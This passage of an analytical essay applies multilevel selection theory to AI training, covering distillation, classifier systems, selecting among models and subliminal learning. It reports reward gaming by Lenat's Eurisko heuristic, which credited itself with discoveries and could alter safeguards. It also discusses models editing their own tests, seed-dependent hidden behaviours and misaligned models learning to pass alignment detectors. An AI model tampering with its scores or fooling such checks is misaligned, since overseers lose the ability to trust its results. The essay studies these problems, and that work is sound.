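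This disagreement persists over time. If developers distil every descendant of R into three new networks, R has 243 descendants after five rounds, and none contains a copy of R's circuits. The size limit does not remove the disagreement, because it links the number of networks to the number of circuits inside them, and those circuits do not descend from R's.

Supervenience still holds, because each distilled network consists entirely of its own weights. But distillation violates an assumption that biologists can normally make, that a new body grows from the cells of an old one. Distillation also fits Okasha's reply to the supervenience argument. R's success as a parent depends on what its circuits do, since they produce the outputs that the daughters learn from, but not on whether the circuits reproduce.

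A defender of Bourrat could count a circuit in the new network as offspring if it does the same job as one in the old network. If all 12 circuits in R's daughters qualify, R has 1.2 offspring per circuit and is ahead of S on both measures. If each daughter had only three circuits, R would have 0.9 and would fall behind S under MLS1, but only until the networks stopped shrinking. Matching the circuits is difficult because networks that perform equally well can compute their answers differently, so some of the new circuits may have no counterpart in R.

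On Bourrat's view, the counts of particles and collectives can also diverge when the two do not fully overlap, but only because the observer is then counting different things. This fairly describes distillation, so his argument gives no reason to treat a distilled lineage as MLS1 under another name. Some cases will fall in between, because developers can start the smaller network with some of the larger one's weights and then train it on the larger one's outputs. Only the circuits that survive this reduction leave copies.

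### What a description leaves out

Even if MLS1 and MLS2 are one process, a description can show some causes and hide others. *Okasha's Unintended Argument for Toolbox Theorizing* (Waters, 2010) finds support for this in Okasha's own book, where Okasha weighs advantages and disadvantages at critical points and sometimes prefers MLS1, sometimes MLS2. The Price approach also splits into several equations that divide up the causes differently. Waters concludes that none of them is uniquely correct and that biologists should treat them as tools for different jobs.

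Most recent writers on multilevel selection are similarly cautious about treating its models as equivalent. *Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026) reviewed 94 studies of group and multilevel selection, 68 of which discussed whether different models are equivalent. Much of that debate is about kin selection, which explains altruism by the genes relatives share.

| Position | Studies |
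|---|---|
| Equivalence depends on the case | 39 |
| Mathematically equivalent, but different as explanations | 14 |
| Equivalent, with no such qualification | 12 |
| Not equivalent | 3 |

One person classified all the studies, and the search covered only titles and keywords, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. But the review's reasoning does not depend on them. Martins and Nomura point out that translating one model into another does not show that both identify the same causes.

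They also found that a study's main question did not predict which type of selection it used. Of the 56 studies that mainly asked which entities selection acts on, 25 used MLS1, 25 used MLS2 and 6 used both. Of the 21 that mainly asked which level has adaptations, 9 used MLS1, 9 used MLS2 and 3 used both. A researcher can therefore apply MLS2 to a family of models without claiming that whole models have adaptations.

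Bourrat (2023), in *A coarse-graining account of individuality*, tests whether a description in terms of collectives is good enough by comparing two predictions. The first is made from the particles and then summarised, and the second is made from a summary of the particles. If the two are close, little is lost by treating the collectives as individuals. In his example, three neighbouring cells are moving in directions of 240, 220 and 200 degrees. Their average, 220, is wrong by at most 20 degrees for any cell. If the directions are 350, 240 and 80 degrees, the average is about 223 and is wrong by up to 143, so treating the three cells as one individual would be misleading.

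A summary also takes less computation. A biologist with 100 calculations, using one per entity at each step, can follow ten particles for 10 steps or two collectives for 50. The saving is far greater for a network with billions of weights, where it may only be feasible to describe whole models.

The drawback of this saving is that the MLS2 description can omit the cause of a change. In the earlier example of refusal rates, it shows that further training lowered the average by 4.75 points but not why. The same drop could have occurred because a circuit that produces refusals weakened or because another circuit grew and overrode it. Developers who wanted to prevent the drop would need to look inside the networks to find out which had happened.

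## What selecting parts and selecting wholes produced in experiments

Since the 1970s, biologists have run experiments on animals, plants and microbes in which they choose which groups reproduce, so they know at least one cause of what evolves next. At about the same time, computer scientists began to build programs that learn by selecting either single rules or whole sets of rules. Both fields therefore have results from selection at a known level.

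Marín, Clark and colleagues counted 280 biological studies of multilevel selection published between 1976 and 2024, 180 of them laboratory experiments, in *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review*. The total is weak evidence that selecting groups works, because a study qualified if it explicitly measured selection at different levels, even if selection among groups turned out not to matter. The review also excluded 166 articles that offered group selection only as a possible explanation, which favours confident claims. Researchers have probably left some negative results unpublished as well, according to Indiana University's *IU biologist’s landmark research expands understanding of evolution and natural selection* (2026). A few experiments with clear designs are more informative than the count.

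### Beetles and hens

Wade (1976), in *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, started each population of flour beetles with 16 adults. After 37 days of breeding, Wade counted the adults and chose which populations would found new ones, taking the largest in one treatment and the smallest in another. In the controls, every population founded exactly one new population, so only selection within populations could act.

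The treatments diverged within three or four generations. After nine rounds, populations selected for large size averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small size averaged 20, according to Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*. The controls fell from over 200 adults to about 50. Choosing the largest populations therefore mostly prevented a decline, leaving them more than three times as large as the controls but apparently no larger than populations had been at the start.

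Cannibalism is a likely cause of the decline. Flour beetles eat the eggs and pupae of their own species, which feeds the cannibal and removes its rivals' young but shrinks the population. Goldsby and colleagues point out that cannibalism was less common in the line selected for large populations and more common in the line selected for small ones. Inbreeding may also have contributed, since a population restarted from 16 beetles nine times loses about a quarter of its genetic variation.

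This experiment is MLS2 because each new population came from one parent population. The MLS1 count would have ranked the populations in the same order at founding, because every daughter population received 16 beetles. A population with three daughters passed on 48 beetles, and a population with one passed on 16.

Hens that share a cage may peck one another to death, and farmers often trim their beaks to prevent it. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes an experiment, begun in 1982, that applied group selection to this problem. Muir housed each sire family (the daughters of one father) together and then selected or rejected the whole family.

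| Measure, per year | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died | 68% | 8.8% |
| Days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per 100 hens per day | 52 | 68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer. Survival time roughly doubled, while the rate of laying rose by about 30%. Most of the change in survival had happened by the third generation.

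Muir also kept an unselected line, housed one hen to a cage. Its mortality in generation 6 was 9.1%, so the selected hens survived as well in shared cages as the unselected hens did alone. This comparison doesn't show how unselected hens would have fared in shared cages by then. Better care over the years could account for part of the fall in deaths.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why selecting cages can succeed where selecting hens would fail. Suppose that nine hens share a cage, and that a gene for pecking adds 10 eggs to a hen's own yearly output but reduces the output of each of her eight cage mates by 3. In a mixed cage, a pecking hen lays 13 more eggs than a peaceful one, so a farmer who breeds from the best layers will spread the gene. If every hen in a cage has the gene, each gains 10 eggs but loses 24. Cages with fewer pecking hens therefore lay more eggs, and breeding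 from the best cages will remove the gene.

Muir's account of the 1996 experiment describes only two lines of hens, one selected by group and one unselected control, and the review *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* describes the same two. A popular version of the story, in ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, adds a line bred from the most productive hen in each cage, which became so violent that egg production fell. Since neither Muir nor the review reports such a line, the experiment shows what selecting cages did, but cannot show that selecting individual hens would have been worse. The review also describes a better comparison, in which Goodnight selected *Arabidopsis*, a small relative of mustard, for leaf area. Selecting groups changed the leaf area, but selecting individual plants did not.

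The hens are closer to MLS1 than the beetles are. Muir's choice determined which hens had offspring, and a cage affected the success of its hens, but cages did not produce new cages. Each new family needed a father and mothers, which breeders normally take from different families to avoid inbreeding. The design also favoured a strong response to selection. *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail* lists small groups, close relatives and the complete removal of failed groups among the conditions that make group selection most effective.

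### Programs that reproduce in groups

In both animal experiments, the experimenter could not stop selection inside the groups. Goldsby and colleagues could switch it off because their organisms were computer programs. These programs copied themselves, mutated and competed for space in 400 separate groups. A program reproduced faster if it performed one of five logic tasks. The two simplest tasks doubled its reproduction rate and the hardest quadrupled it, so selection inside a group favoured the hardest task.

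Selection between groups favoured variety. At regular intervals the software ran 400 tournaments, each between five groups drawn at random, and copied whichever group performed the most kinds of task. A group that was better than all the others was copied about five times on average. This is MLS2, since each new group was a mutated copy of one parent group.

| Selection at work | Kinds of task per group (maximum 5) |
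|---|---|
| Neither | 0.89 |
| Within groups only | 0.77 |
| Between groups only | 4.46 |
| Both | 4.51 |

Selection between groups was necessary for variety, and adding selection within groups did no harm. But the conflict between the two levels was mild, because every task brought its performer some reward. When the researchers changed the rewards so that every task slowed its performer down, groups under both kinds of selection performed 3.66 tasks, compared with 4.46 for groups under between-group selection alone.

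Goldsby and colleagues also varied how often groups competed and how much they mixed. Making the interval between tournaments ten times as long lowered the average only from 4.71 tasks to 3.85. Mixing lowered the average much more, from 4.51 to 2.99 when 5% of offspring landed in a different group from their parent, and to 2.05 at 20%. The programs had also adapted to time their tasks to the tournament schedule, and they did worse when the researchers moved them to a different one.

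### Communities of microbes

The microbes in a community can go through many generations between rounds of selection, which gives competition among them more time to act. Only 13 of the 280 studies in the review by Marín and colleagues selected at the community level.

ProSocial World describes an early experiment by William Swenson and the biologist David Sloan Wilson. They grew *Arabidopsis* in pots of sterilised soil, adding to each pot six grams of living soil from a single well-mixed source. Once the plants had grown, they started the next set of pots with soil from under the largest plants and, in a separate line, from under the smallest. The plants always came from the same kind of seed, so any lasting change had to be in the soil. Over several rounds the two lines diverged.

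Whether such an experiment is MLS1 or MLS2 depends on how the experimenters use the chosen soil. If they mix soil from several pots and spread the mixture over the new ones, no new pot has a single parent, so it makes sense to count microbes rather than pots, as in MLS1. If they use each chosen pot to seed its own new pots, the new pots are its offspring, as in MLS2.

Suppose an experimenter selects communities of cells for producing a useful chemical, but making the chemical slows a cell's division. Between rounds, cells that make it divide 20 times and cells that don't divide 21 times. The ratio of non-makers to makers then doubles every round, so non-makers that begin as 1% of the cells are a majority after seven rounds. The experimenter can prevent this only if some communities start a round with a smaller share of non-makers than others. Communities founded from small samples differ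 in this way by chance. If half the cells in the source are non-makers, their share typically varies by about 11 percentage points in either direction in samples of 20 cells, but by only 0.05 points in samples of a million.

A community started from a small sample may do well merely because it began with a lucky mixture. Xie, Yuan and Shou explored this problem in *Simulations Reveal Challenges to Artificial Community Selection and Possible Strategies for Success* (2019), where two simulated species had to cooperate to make a product that slowed the growth of the cells making it. Improvement stalled easily, but it went better when the experimenter suppressed the cells that contributed nothing and controlled how much of each species went into a new community.

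Jones, Meynell and colleagues (2023), in *The role of the ecological scaffold in the origin and maintenance*, simulated selection within a single population, with no experimenter choosing among groups. Their altruistic microbes took up food 2% more slowly than selfish ones but lowered the death rate of the whole population. With plenty of food, an altruistic population was about 2,400 times as likely to turn selfish as a selfish one was to turn altruistic. With a tenth of the food, the first change was only about twice as likely as the second, because the populations were so small (16 to 100 cells) that chance mattered more than the 2% handicap.

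Competition inside a group is much weaker when its members are nearly identical. Indiana University mentions an experiment in which yeast formed clusters visible to the naked eye after 600 rounds of selection for larger groups. In these yeast, new cells stay attached to the cells they budded from, and new clusters start when pieces break off. A cluster therefore contains close relatives and has a single parent cluster. This is MLS2 with very little conflict inside the collectives, and it produced a structure the original yeast did not have.

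### Single rules and whole rule sets

Learning classifier systems are programs that learn rules of the form "in this situation, do that". John Holland developed the first at the University of Michigan in the 1970s, and Stephen Smith built an alternative at the University of Pittsburgh in 1980. In the Michigan design, the program is one set of rules and individual rules reproduce, while in the Pittsburgh design, the program holds many complete rule sets and whole sets reproduce.

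The Michigan design needs a way to decide how much each rule deserves. Holland's method, the bucket brigade, gives every rule a strength and works like a market:

1. Every rule that fits the current situation bids a fixed share of its strength.
2. The program picks a winner, usually the highest bidder, and carries out its action.
3. The winner pays its bid to the rule that acted just before it.
4. If the action earns a reward, the winner keeps it.

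From time to time the program recombines and mutates its strongest rules, and writes the new rules over weak ones.

Suppose rule A always leads to rule B, B earns a reward of 100, and each rule starts with a strength of 100 and bids 10% of its strength. In the first round, B gives up 10 and receives 100, which raises its strength to 190. A gives up 10 and receives 10 from B, so it gains nothing. In the second round, A gives up 10 and receives 19, which raises its strength to 109. If this continues, both rules approach a strength of 1,000, where a bid of 10% equals the reward, so A ends up with as much credit as B.

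But credit takes time to reach the early rules. A rule nine steps before the reward gains nothing until the tenth round. If the program deletes weak rules before then, it can break a chain in which every rule was necessary.

A rule the program needs can also lose to a rival that earns more elsewhere. Suppose two situations come up equally often. Turning left earns 1,000 in the first and nothing in the second, where turning right earns 100. If the program has a rule that always turns left, and no rule for the first situation alone, that rule earns 500 on average. In the second situation it outbids the correct rule, which can earn only 100. Like the pecking hen, it succeeds partly at its neighbours' expense. It is also more likely to be chosen as a parent, so its copies may replace the correct rule altogether.

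The Pittsburgh design avoids this because it never divides the credit. A set that always turns left averages 500 and a set with a correct rule for each situation averages 550, so the second set has more offspring. A rule spreads only by belonging to a successful set, but useless rules in that set spread too. Testing is also slow. Trying 50 rule sets on 1,000 situations each takes 50,000 trials for one generation, whereas a Michigan program can adjust its rules after every trial.

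Later researchers reduced the problem while still selecting individual rules. Stewart Wilson's XCS, a Michigan system from 1995, bases a rule's fitness on how accurately it predicts its reward. It therefore favors the rule for turning right, which correctly predicts 100, over the rule that always turns left, which predicts 500 and is wrong by 500 every time. XCS also chooses parents from among rules that apply to the same situation, so a rule for a high-reward situation does not automatically displace a rule for a low-reward one. Competition among parts can therefore produce a good whole if the measure of a part's success is well designed.

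Each basic design selects at only one level. A Michigan program has only one collective, so selection acts only among the rules inside it. In a Pittsburgh program, whole rule sets reproduce, which fits MLS2, and each new set usually has two parents, but the rules inside a set do not compete to reproduce. SAMUEL, which John Grefenstette developed around 1990, combined the approaches by breeding whole rule sets while also keeping a strength for each rule.

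### A heuristic that took credit

Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko invented concepts in mathematics and other fields. It also invented heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its search. Every heuristic had a score of up to 1,000, called Worth, which rose when the heuristic contributed to a valuable discovery. Heuristics with higher Worth had more influence on what the program did next.

In his 1983 paper on Eurisko, Lenat recounts that one of the first heuristics the program invented soon had a Worth of 999. He found that whenever the program made a promising conjecture, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. Such behavior was hard to prevent because heuristics had access to the program's code, including any safeguard he added. He eventually put a small part of the code where no heuristic could change it.

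Eurisko, like a Michigan classifier system, was a single program whose parts had separate scores, so the heuristic's success was entirely within one collective. If Lenat had instead selected whole programs, by running 20 copies and keeping those whose discoveries he judged best, the heuristic would have given a copy no advantage, because it discovered nothing. It could still have survived by luck in a copy that did well for other reasons.

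### Separate credit and a shared loss

Beetles leave their own offspring, and rules and heuristics had their own scores, but training adjusts all of a network's weights to reduce one shared loss. Eurisko's trick therefore has no direct counterpart in a circuit, because there is no list of discoverers to edit and a circuit that contributes nothing to the output has no effect on the loss.

The rule that always turns left is also less of a threat in a network that learns from correct answers. If one circuit pushes towards "left" in both situations, the network still makes an error in the second, and that error strengthens a circuit for "right" however well the first circuit does elsewhere. Reinforcement learning protects less against the rule, because the network has to try turning right before it can learn that doing so is rewarded, and because a reward of 100 produces a smaller update than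 a reward of 1,000 unless the developers rescale the rewards.

Chains of parts are easier to train with gradients in one respect, because a single update reaches every weight in the chain, whereas the bucket brigade passes credit back one step per round. But weights that depend on each other can still change slowly at first. In a circuit of ten weights in a row, each equal to 0.1, the slope for any one weight is a billionth of what it would be if the other nine were equal to 1. Parts that are useful only together form slowly under both methods, although training doesn't delete the weak ones unless the developers add something like weight decay.

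Mixture-of-experts models restore a version of separate credit. Each model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each piece of text to only a few of them. An expert that the router picks early gets more training, improves, and so gets picked more often, while the others stay weak. Developers commonly add a term to the loss that spreads the text more evenly. The whole network still has one loss, but the experts compete for the chance to learn, as rules do in the Michigan design.

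The results on selecting wholes apply more directly to choosing among models. A developer who scores complete networks does not need to know which circuit produced a good score, just as Muir did not need to know which hen did the pecking. Copying a network also preserves its combination of circuits exactly, whereas sexual reproduction broke up the hens' combinations of genes in every generation.

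The problem in the microbe experiments applies only partly to AI training. Competition within the communities undid the selection between them because it favoured cells that the experimenter did not want. Gradient updates undo selection between models only if the loss favours something that the developers select against. If the training score favours confident answers, for instance, each round of training will undo some of what developers gained by choosing models that admit uncertainty, and longer training between choices will usually undo more.

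Lenat's solution applies here too, since whatever is being evaluated must not be able to tamper with its score. If a model in reinforcement learning can edit the tests that check its code, it can earn a high reward without solving the problem. But in this case the whole network gains, so selecting among networks by the same tests would also favour cheating. Selecting among whole copies of Eurisko would have helped only because Lenat could judge their discoveries himself.

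## How far choosing among models can shift them

Developers have few whole models to choose from. A company may train ten candidates, or a hundred small ones, while a single run contains many thousands of gradient updates. The effect of a choice depends on how much the candidates differ, how strictly the developers choose, and how much of the winner's advantage the models derived from it inherit.

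### What one choice can gain

Naming one item out of *N* takes log₂*N* yes-or-no answers, or bits. Picking the best of ten models therefore carries at most 3.3 bits of information into the next generation. The blog post *Selection As Noisy Channel* collects an equivalent result from population genetics. Suppose a favoured variant has a small advantage *s* and a frequency *p*. While some individuals lack the variant, average fitness falls short of its maximum by about *s*(1 − *p*) per generation, and the variant's frequency rises by about *sp*(1 − *p*). The total shortfall until everyone has the variant is

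∫ s(1 − p) ÷ [sp(1 − p)] dp = ∫ dp ÷ p = −ln p₀

where *p*₀ is the starting frequency. The advantage *s* cancels because stronger selection costs more per generation but finishes sooner. One model among ten has a frequency of 1/10, and −ln(1/10) is 2.3 natural units, or 3.3 bits.

Bits measure how specific a choice is, not how far it moves a trait. For that we also need to know how the trait varies. If it follows a normal distribution and the developers measure it exactly, the best of *N* candidates leads the average by the following amounts:

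| Candidates | Bits, at most | Average lead of the best, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 3.24 |

For example, if candidates refuse 30% of requests on average with a standard deviation of 4 points, the highest of ten will refuse about 36%. Training a thousand candidates instead of ten takes a hundred times as much compute but only about doubles the highest candidate's lead over the average.

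### The breeder's equation

Animal breeders predict the next generation with a short formula:

response = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is the chosen parents' lead over the average candidate, and the response is the part of that lead their offspring keep. Heritability is the share of the variation that parents pass on. *Trait heritability in major transitions* (Herron, Zamani-Dahaj and Ratcliff, 2018) points out that heritability matters as much as the strength of selection, although biologists who study how collectives evolve have paid it less attention.

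If a trait is normally distributed, the best of ten models will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If heritability is 0.5, its daughters will on average be 1.54 × 0.5 = 0.77 standard deviations above that mean. The rest of the winner's lead came from things it does not pass on, such as a lucky test result.

In the MLS2 equation, the selection differential is the covariance term, and the loss between parents and daughters is part of the transmission bias. In the earlier example of refusal rates, the chosen models led by 7.5 points and their daughters by 2.75, which suggests a heritability of 0.37. But the further training may have lowered refusals in every daughter, in which case heritability could be higher than this estimate. To check, developers would have to give the same training to daughters of the models they rejected, much as Muir kept an unselected line of hens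 for comparison.

Four rounds of choosing the best of ten would give a shift of 4 × 0.77 = 3.1 standard deviations, while choosing once from 40 candidates would give only 1.1 for the same number of runs. But the rounds add up only if developers train each generation from the previous winner and the daughter models differ in ways they can pass on. If further training produces daughters that vary only half as much as the original candidates, the next round adds about 0.39 instead of 0.77.

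### Traits outside the test

Choosing a model by its test score also shifts any trait that correlates with the score. If the correlation is 0.3, picking the best of ten shifts the untested trait by 0.3 × 1.54 = 0.46 standard deviations on average. If that trait is a harmful tendency, the chance that the chosen model is among the worst 5% of candidates on it rises from 5% to about 11%. This resembles a cross-level by-product, except that both traits belong to the whole network. A negative correlation would make the shift beneficial, but the test score alone doesn't show whether the correlation is positive or negative.

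The correlation can be much stronger than 0.3. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models to show a persona, such as unsafe behaviour, in one domain and measured how often it appeared in others. When they varied the learning rate, weight decay and length of training, the rates inside and outside the training domain fell roughly on a straight line after a conversion based on the normal curve. Choosing the model with the lowest rate in the training domain would therefore usually lower the rate elsewhere. But a developer who wanted the persona in only one domain would find few suitable models. For unsafe behaviour, fine-tuning only the later layers produced a shallower line, with models learning the behaviour strongly in the training domain but showing less of it elsewhere.

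### How much runs differ

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) is a well-known study of how much training runs vary. It fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies had the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small output layer. On new examples similar to the training data, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On sentence pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Guessing would score 50%. The weaker models tended to assume that two sentences made of the same words mean the same thing.

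*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis that found the better and worse runs in separate low-loss regions of the space of possible weights. A small gradient step would therefore probably not turn one kind of model into the other, but a developer could pick a model of the better kind.

Traits do not always follow the normal distribution used to calculate the 1.54, either. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that networks trained to add numbers fell into two clusters, one that could handle longer sums than those in training and one that mostly could not. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found similarly random jumps in language models when the models learned the attention patterns a task needed. If 10% of runs acquire an ability, the chance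 that at least one of ten has it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Choosing one model from the ten can then add the entire ability in a single step, if the test detects it.

The evidence on safety is less clear. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on two harmless datasets, using five random seeds (numbers that determine a run's random choices) for each pairing, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each resulting model fulfilled. Among 20 combinations of model, dataset and training length, the one with the largest gap between seeds had shares ranging from 0.73 to 0.82. Chance in the models' answers would produce a spread of at most about 0.05 between five identical models, so the seeds probably made some real difference, though selecting the largest of 20 gaps weakens this evidence. Fraser and colleagues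 also got different scores when they tested the same model repeatedly.

Such noise can look like variation between models. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) examined emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it behave badly in general. Models trained on different learning schedules seemed to differ in how misaligned they became, but the largest difference shrank steadily as the number of test answers grew. Developers who picked the best of these models from a short test would mostly have been choosing based on chance differences in the results, which daughter models do not inherit.

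At least some unwanted traits depend on the seed. *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* describes an experiment in which models trained with some seeds acquired a hidden behaviour and others did not, with no matching jump in the training loss.

### Heredity through copied weights

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) comes closest to measuring heritability in networks. The researchers pretrained models with 43 different seeds, fine-tuned each with ten further seeds, and scored how well the resulting models generalised. The pretraining seed accounted for 73.6% of the variation. Biologists calculate heritability in clones the same way, as the share of variation that lies between clones rather than within them. If the scores are roughly normal, the best of ten pretrained models, chosen by score after one fine-tuning run, would be expected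 to score 1.54 × 0.736 = 1.13 standard deviations above average in its next run.

The differences between pretrained models persisted when the researchers compared 266 of them at almost the same pretraining loss, so a developer could not have found the good ones by choosing the lowest loss. The researchers also took ten seeds and paired each one's starting weights with every other's data order. A seed's original score predicted neither how well its starting weights did with other data orders (a correlation of −0.12) nor how well its data order did with other starting weights (0.02), so the advantage came from the combination of the two. Daughter models can inherit that advantage through the trained weights, but a developer who reused only the winner's starting weights or only its data order would probably lose it.

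Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, compared the influence of a model's pretrained parent with that of its fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number. Models with the same parent had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. On a scale from −1 to 1, where higher values mean more distinct groups, grouping by parent scored 0.104, grouping by data 0.028, and random grouping 0.014. Even 0.104 is a low score, though, and individual biases also varied with the random seed. Parent also mattered more than data in models based on Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

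A network's traits might even be more heritable than those of its circuits. Herron and colleagues showed that in biology, the traits of a whole are often more heritable than those of its parts. Suppose that 40% of the variation in cell size lies between clones, 10% between colonies of the same clone, and 50% between cells in the same colony. The heritability of cell size is then 0.4. But a colony's average size cancels out the differences between its cells, so the heritability of the average is 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. They proved that in clonal colonies with a fixed number of cells, the total or average of a cell trait is always at least as heritable as the trait itself.

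For networks, this result applies only to traits that many circuits contribute to, and only if further training changes those circuits independently, because the effect comes from averaging across many circuits. Herron and colleagues also found that heritability could be lower for colonies than for cells when colonies lived in different conditions, because all the cells in a colony then changed together. The same could happen with daughter models that receive different fine-tuning data, since each model's data could change its circuits together.

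### Heredity through training data

Distillation can pass on traits that do not appear in the data, even though it copies no weights. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, for example, and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answers that contain more than numbers and fine-tune a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than before, although it was never given the instruction.

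Cloud and colleagues found the effect when the teacher and student came from the same model, but not between models with independent starting weights. Their explanation, according to *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026), considers a single gradient step. A simplified version is as follows. Let Δ be the small change in weights that turned the original model into the teacher, and let *J* be the table of slopes of every output with respect to every weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original's by *J*Δ. If the student starts from the original weights and learns to match these outputs under squared error, its first step is proportional to *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The part of this step that points along Δ is proportional to

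Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²

which is never negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's weights, even if the outputs have nothing to do with cats. A student with other starting weights has a different *J*, so it has no such guarantee.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a shared start helps but is not necessary. They trained students on number lists and compared them with control students whose teachers had no preference. For Pythia, a family of small open language models, the results were:

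| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Preferences also passed between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures. When the student instead learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, teachers from the student's own model had no consistent advantage. Heredity therefore depends on the distillation method as well as on how closely the teacher and student are related. It also depends on which model is the teacher, since some checkpoints passed preferences on well but acquired them poorly.

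Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They mostly used LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. The effect was strongest for additions of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student named wolves 50% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but only 13% of the time with no system prompt. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the weights, so the effect is not purely due to LoRA. But they mainly studied animal preferences in very small models, often after enough training to damage the students' language. There is little basis yet for estimating the heritability of more serious traits in large models.

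Traits that developers want don't always survive distillation. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) tested eight methods for stopping a model from relying on misleading patterns in its data. Students often relied on these patterns more than their teachers did, though starting a student from the teacher's weights helped. A company could therefore choose a model for a good trait and lose that trait in distillation, while an unwanted preference passes to the student through data that looks harmless.

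### Choice compared with gradient updates

Suppose a network has 30 weights and each has to move either up or down. One gradient update gives all 30 directions. Choosing the best of ten randomly altered copies supplies at most 3.3 bits, so setting 30 independent directions would take at least ten rounds and 100 copies. For a billion weights, it would take about 300 million rounds. This exaggerates the difference, because the gradients of different weights are related and each batch is noisy, but gradient training clearly provides far more information than selection.

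McCoy and colleagues' results show the same contrast in performance. Guessing among the three possible answers would be right about a third of the time, and fine-tuning raised accuracy to about 84%. Choosing the best of the 100 runs would add less than 1.2 points, because training had brought all of them to nearly the same level. On sentences with the subject and object swapped, where training had not fixed the outcome, the choice of run could change accuracy by up to 66 points. Choosing among models therefore has the most influence over behaviour that the training loss does not determine.

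Choice is also less likely than training to produce models that merely fool the test. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates this with invented figures. Suppose that 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, meaning one that behaves as intended. Aligned models pass a test 90% of the time and misaligned ones 10%. If the developer tries ideas at random until a model passes, it is aligned with probability

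0.1 × 0.9 ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

If the developer instead adds the test to the loss, gradient updates may just teach misaligned models to pass it, in which case the probability stays near 10%. The post presents this second figure as a guess about how training would behave.

The 50% figure assumes that ideas succeed or fail independently. A reader of the post objected that alignment might be easy, so that many ideas work, or hard, so that almost none do. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. If the first model tested passes, the probability that it is aligned is still 50%. If one model fails before another passes, the probability that the passing model is aligned is only 10%, and after two failures it is about 1%. If all the candidates are misaligned, testing more of them only raises the chance that a misaligned model passes.

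### Choosing what to try next

These calculations assume that developers only accept or reject finished models. In practice, as the post concedes, developers also change the data, the rewards or the training method after seeing the results. A choice between two reward rules carries only one bit, but it can redirect every later update. The limit of log₂*N* bits therefore restricts how precisely developers can control the result by picking winners, but not how large the effects can be. Developers who read a model's mistakes and write new training examples also pass on far more information than they would by only picking a winner.

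This is a good objection to calling developers' influence weak, but it doesn't show that selection among models is stronger. The changes reach the daughter models through training, so they count as transmission bias.

Steering can also make the test less informative. Suppose developers keep adjusting their methods after failures, until misaligned models pass 30% of the time instead of 10%. In the earlier example, a pass then means a 25% chance of alignment rather than 50%. If misaligned models eventually pass as often as aligned ones, the chance falls back to 10%. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, argues that training and testing were never cleanly separated, since almost everything in a training loss already correlates with alignment to some degree. It recommends using some measures in training and reserving others, because developers need measures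 they have not trained on to judge the result.

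## The level at which goals form

A goal here means an internal state that steers behaviour towards an outcome across different situations. A model can do well on a developer's tests without having a goal, or while having one that nobody intended. A goal can also differ from the criterion that determined which circuits grew or which models had descendants. Selection among circuits does not necessarily give circuits goals, and the same is true of selection among models. Biologists once inferred the properties of animal groups from the level of selection in much the same way, and the problems they found with that reasoning apply to networks too.

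### Group benefits and group adaptations

In *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), the biologist George Williams made the classic objection that a trait can be good for a group without having evolved for that reason. If predators catch the slowest deer, later generations run faster, and the herd as a whole may be less likely to die out. Williams called the result a herd of fleet deer rather than a fleet herd of deer, because selection among individual deer fully explains the increase in speed and the benefit to the herd is incidental. A group adaptation would be a trait that exists because groups with it did better than groups without it.

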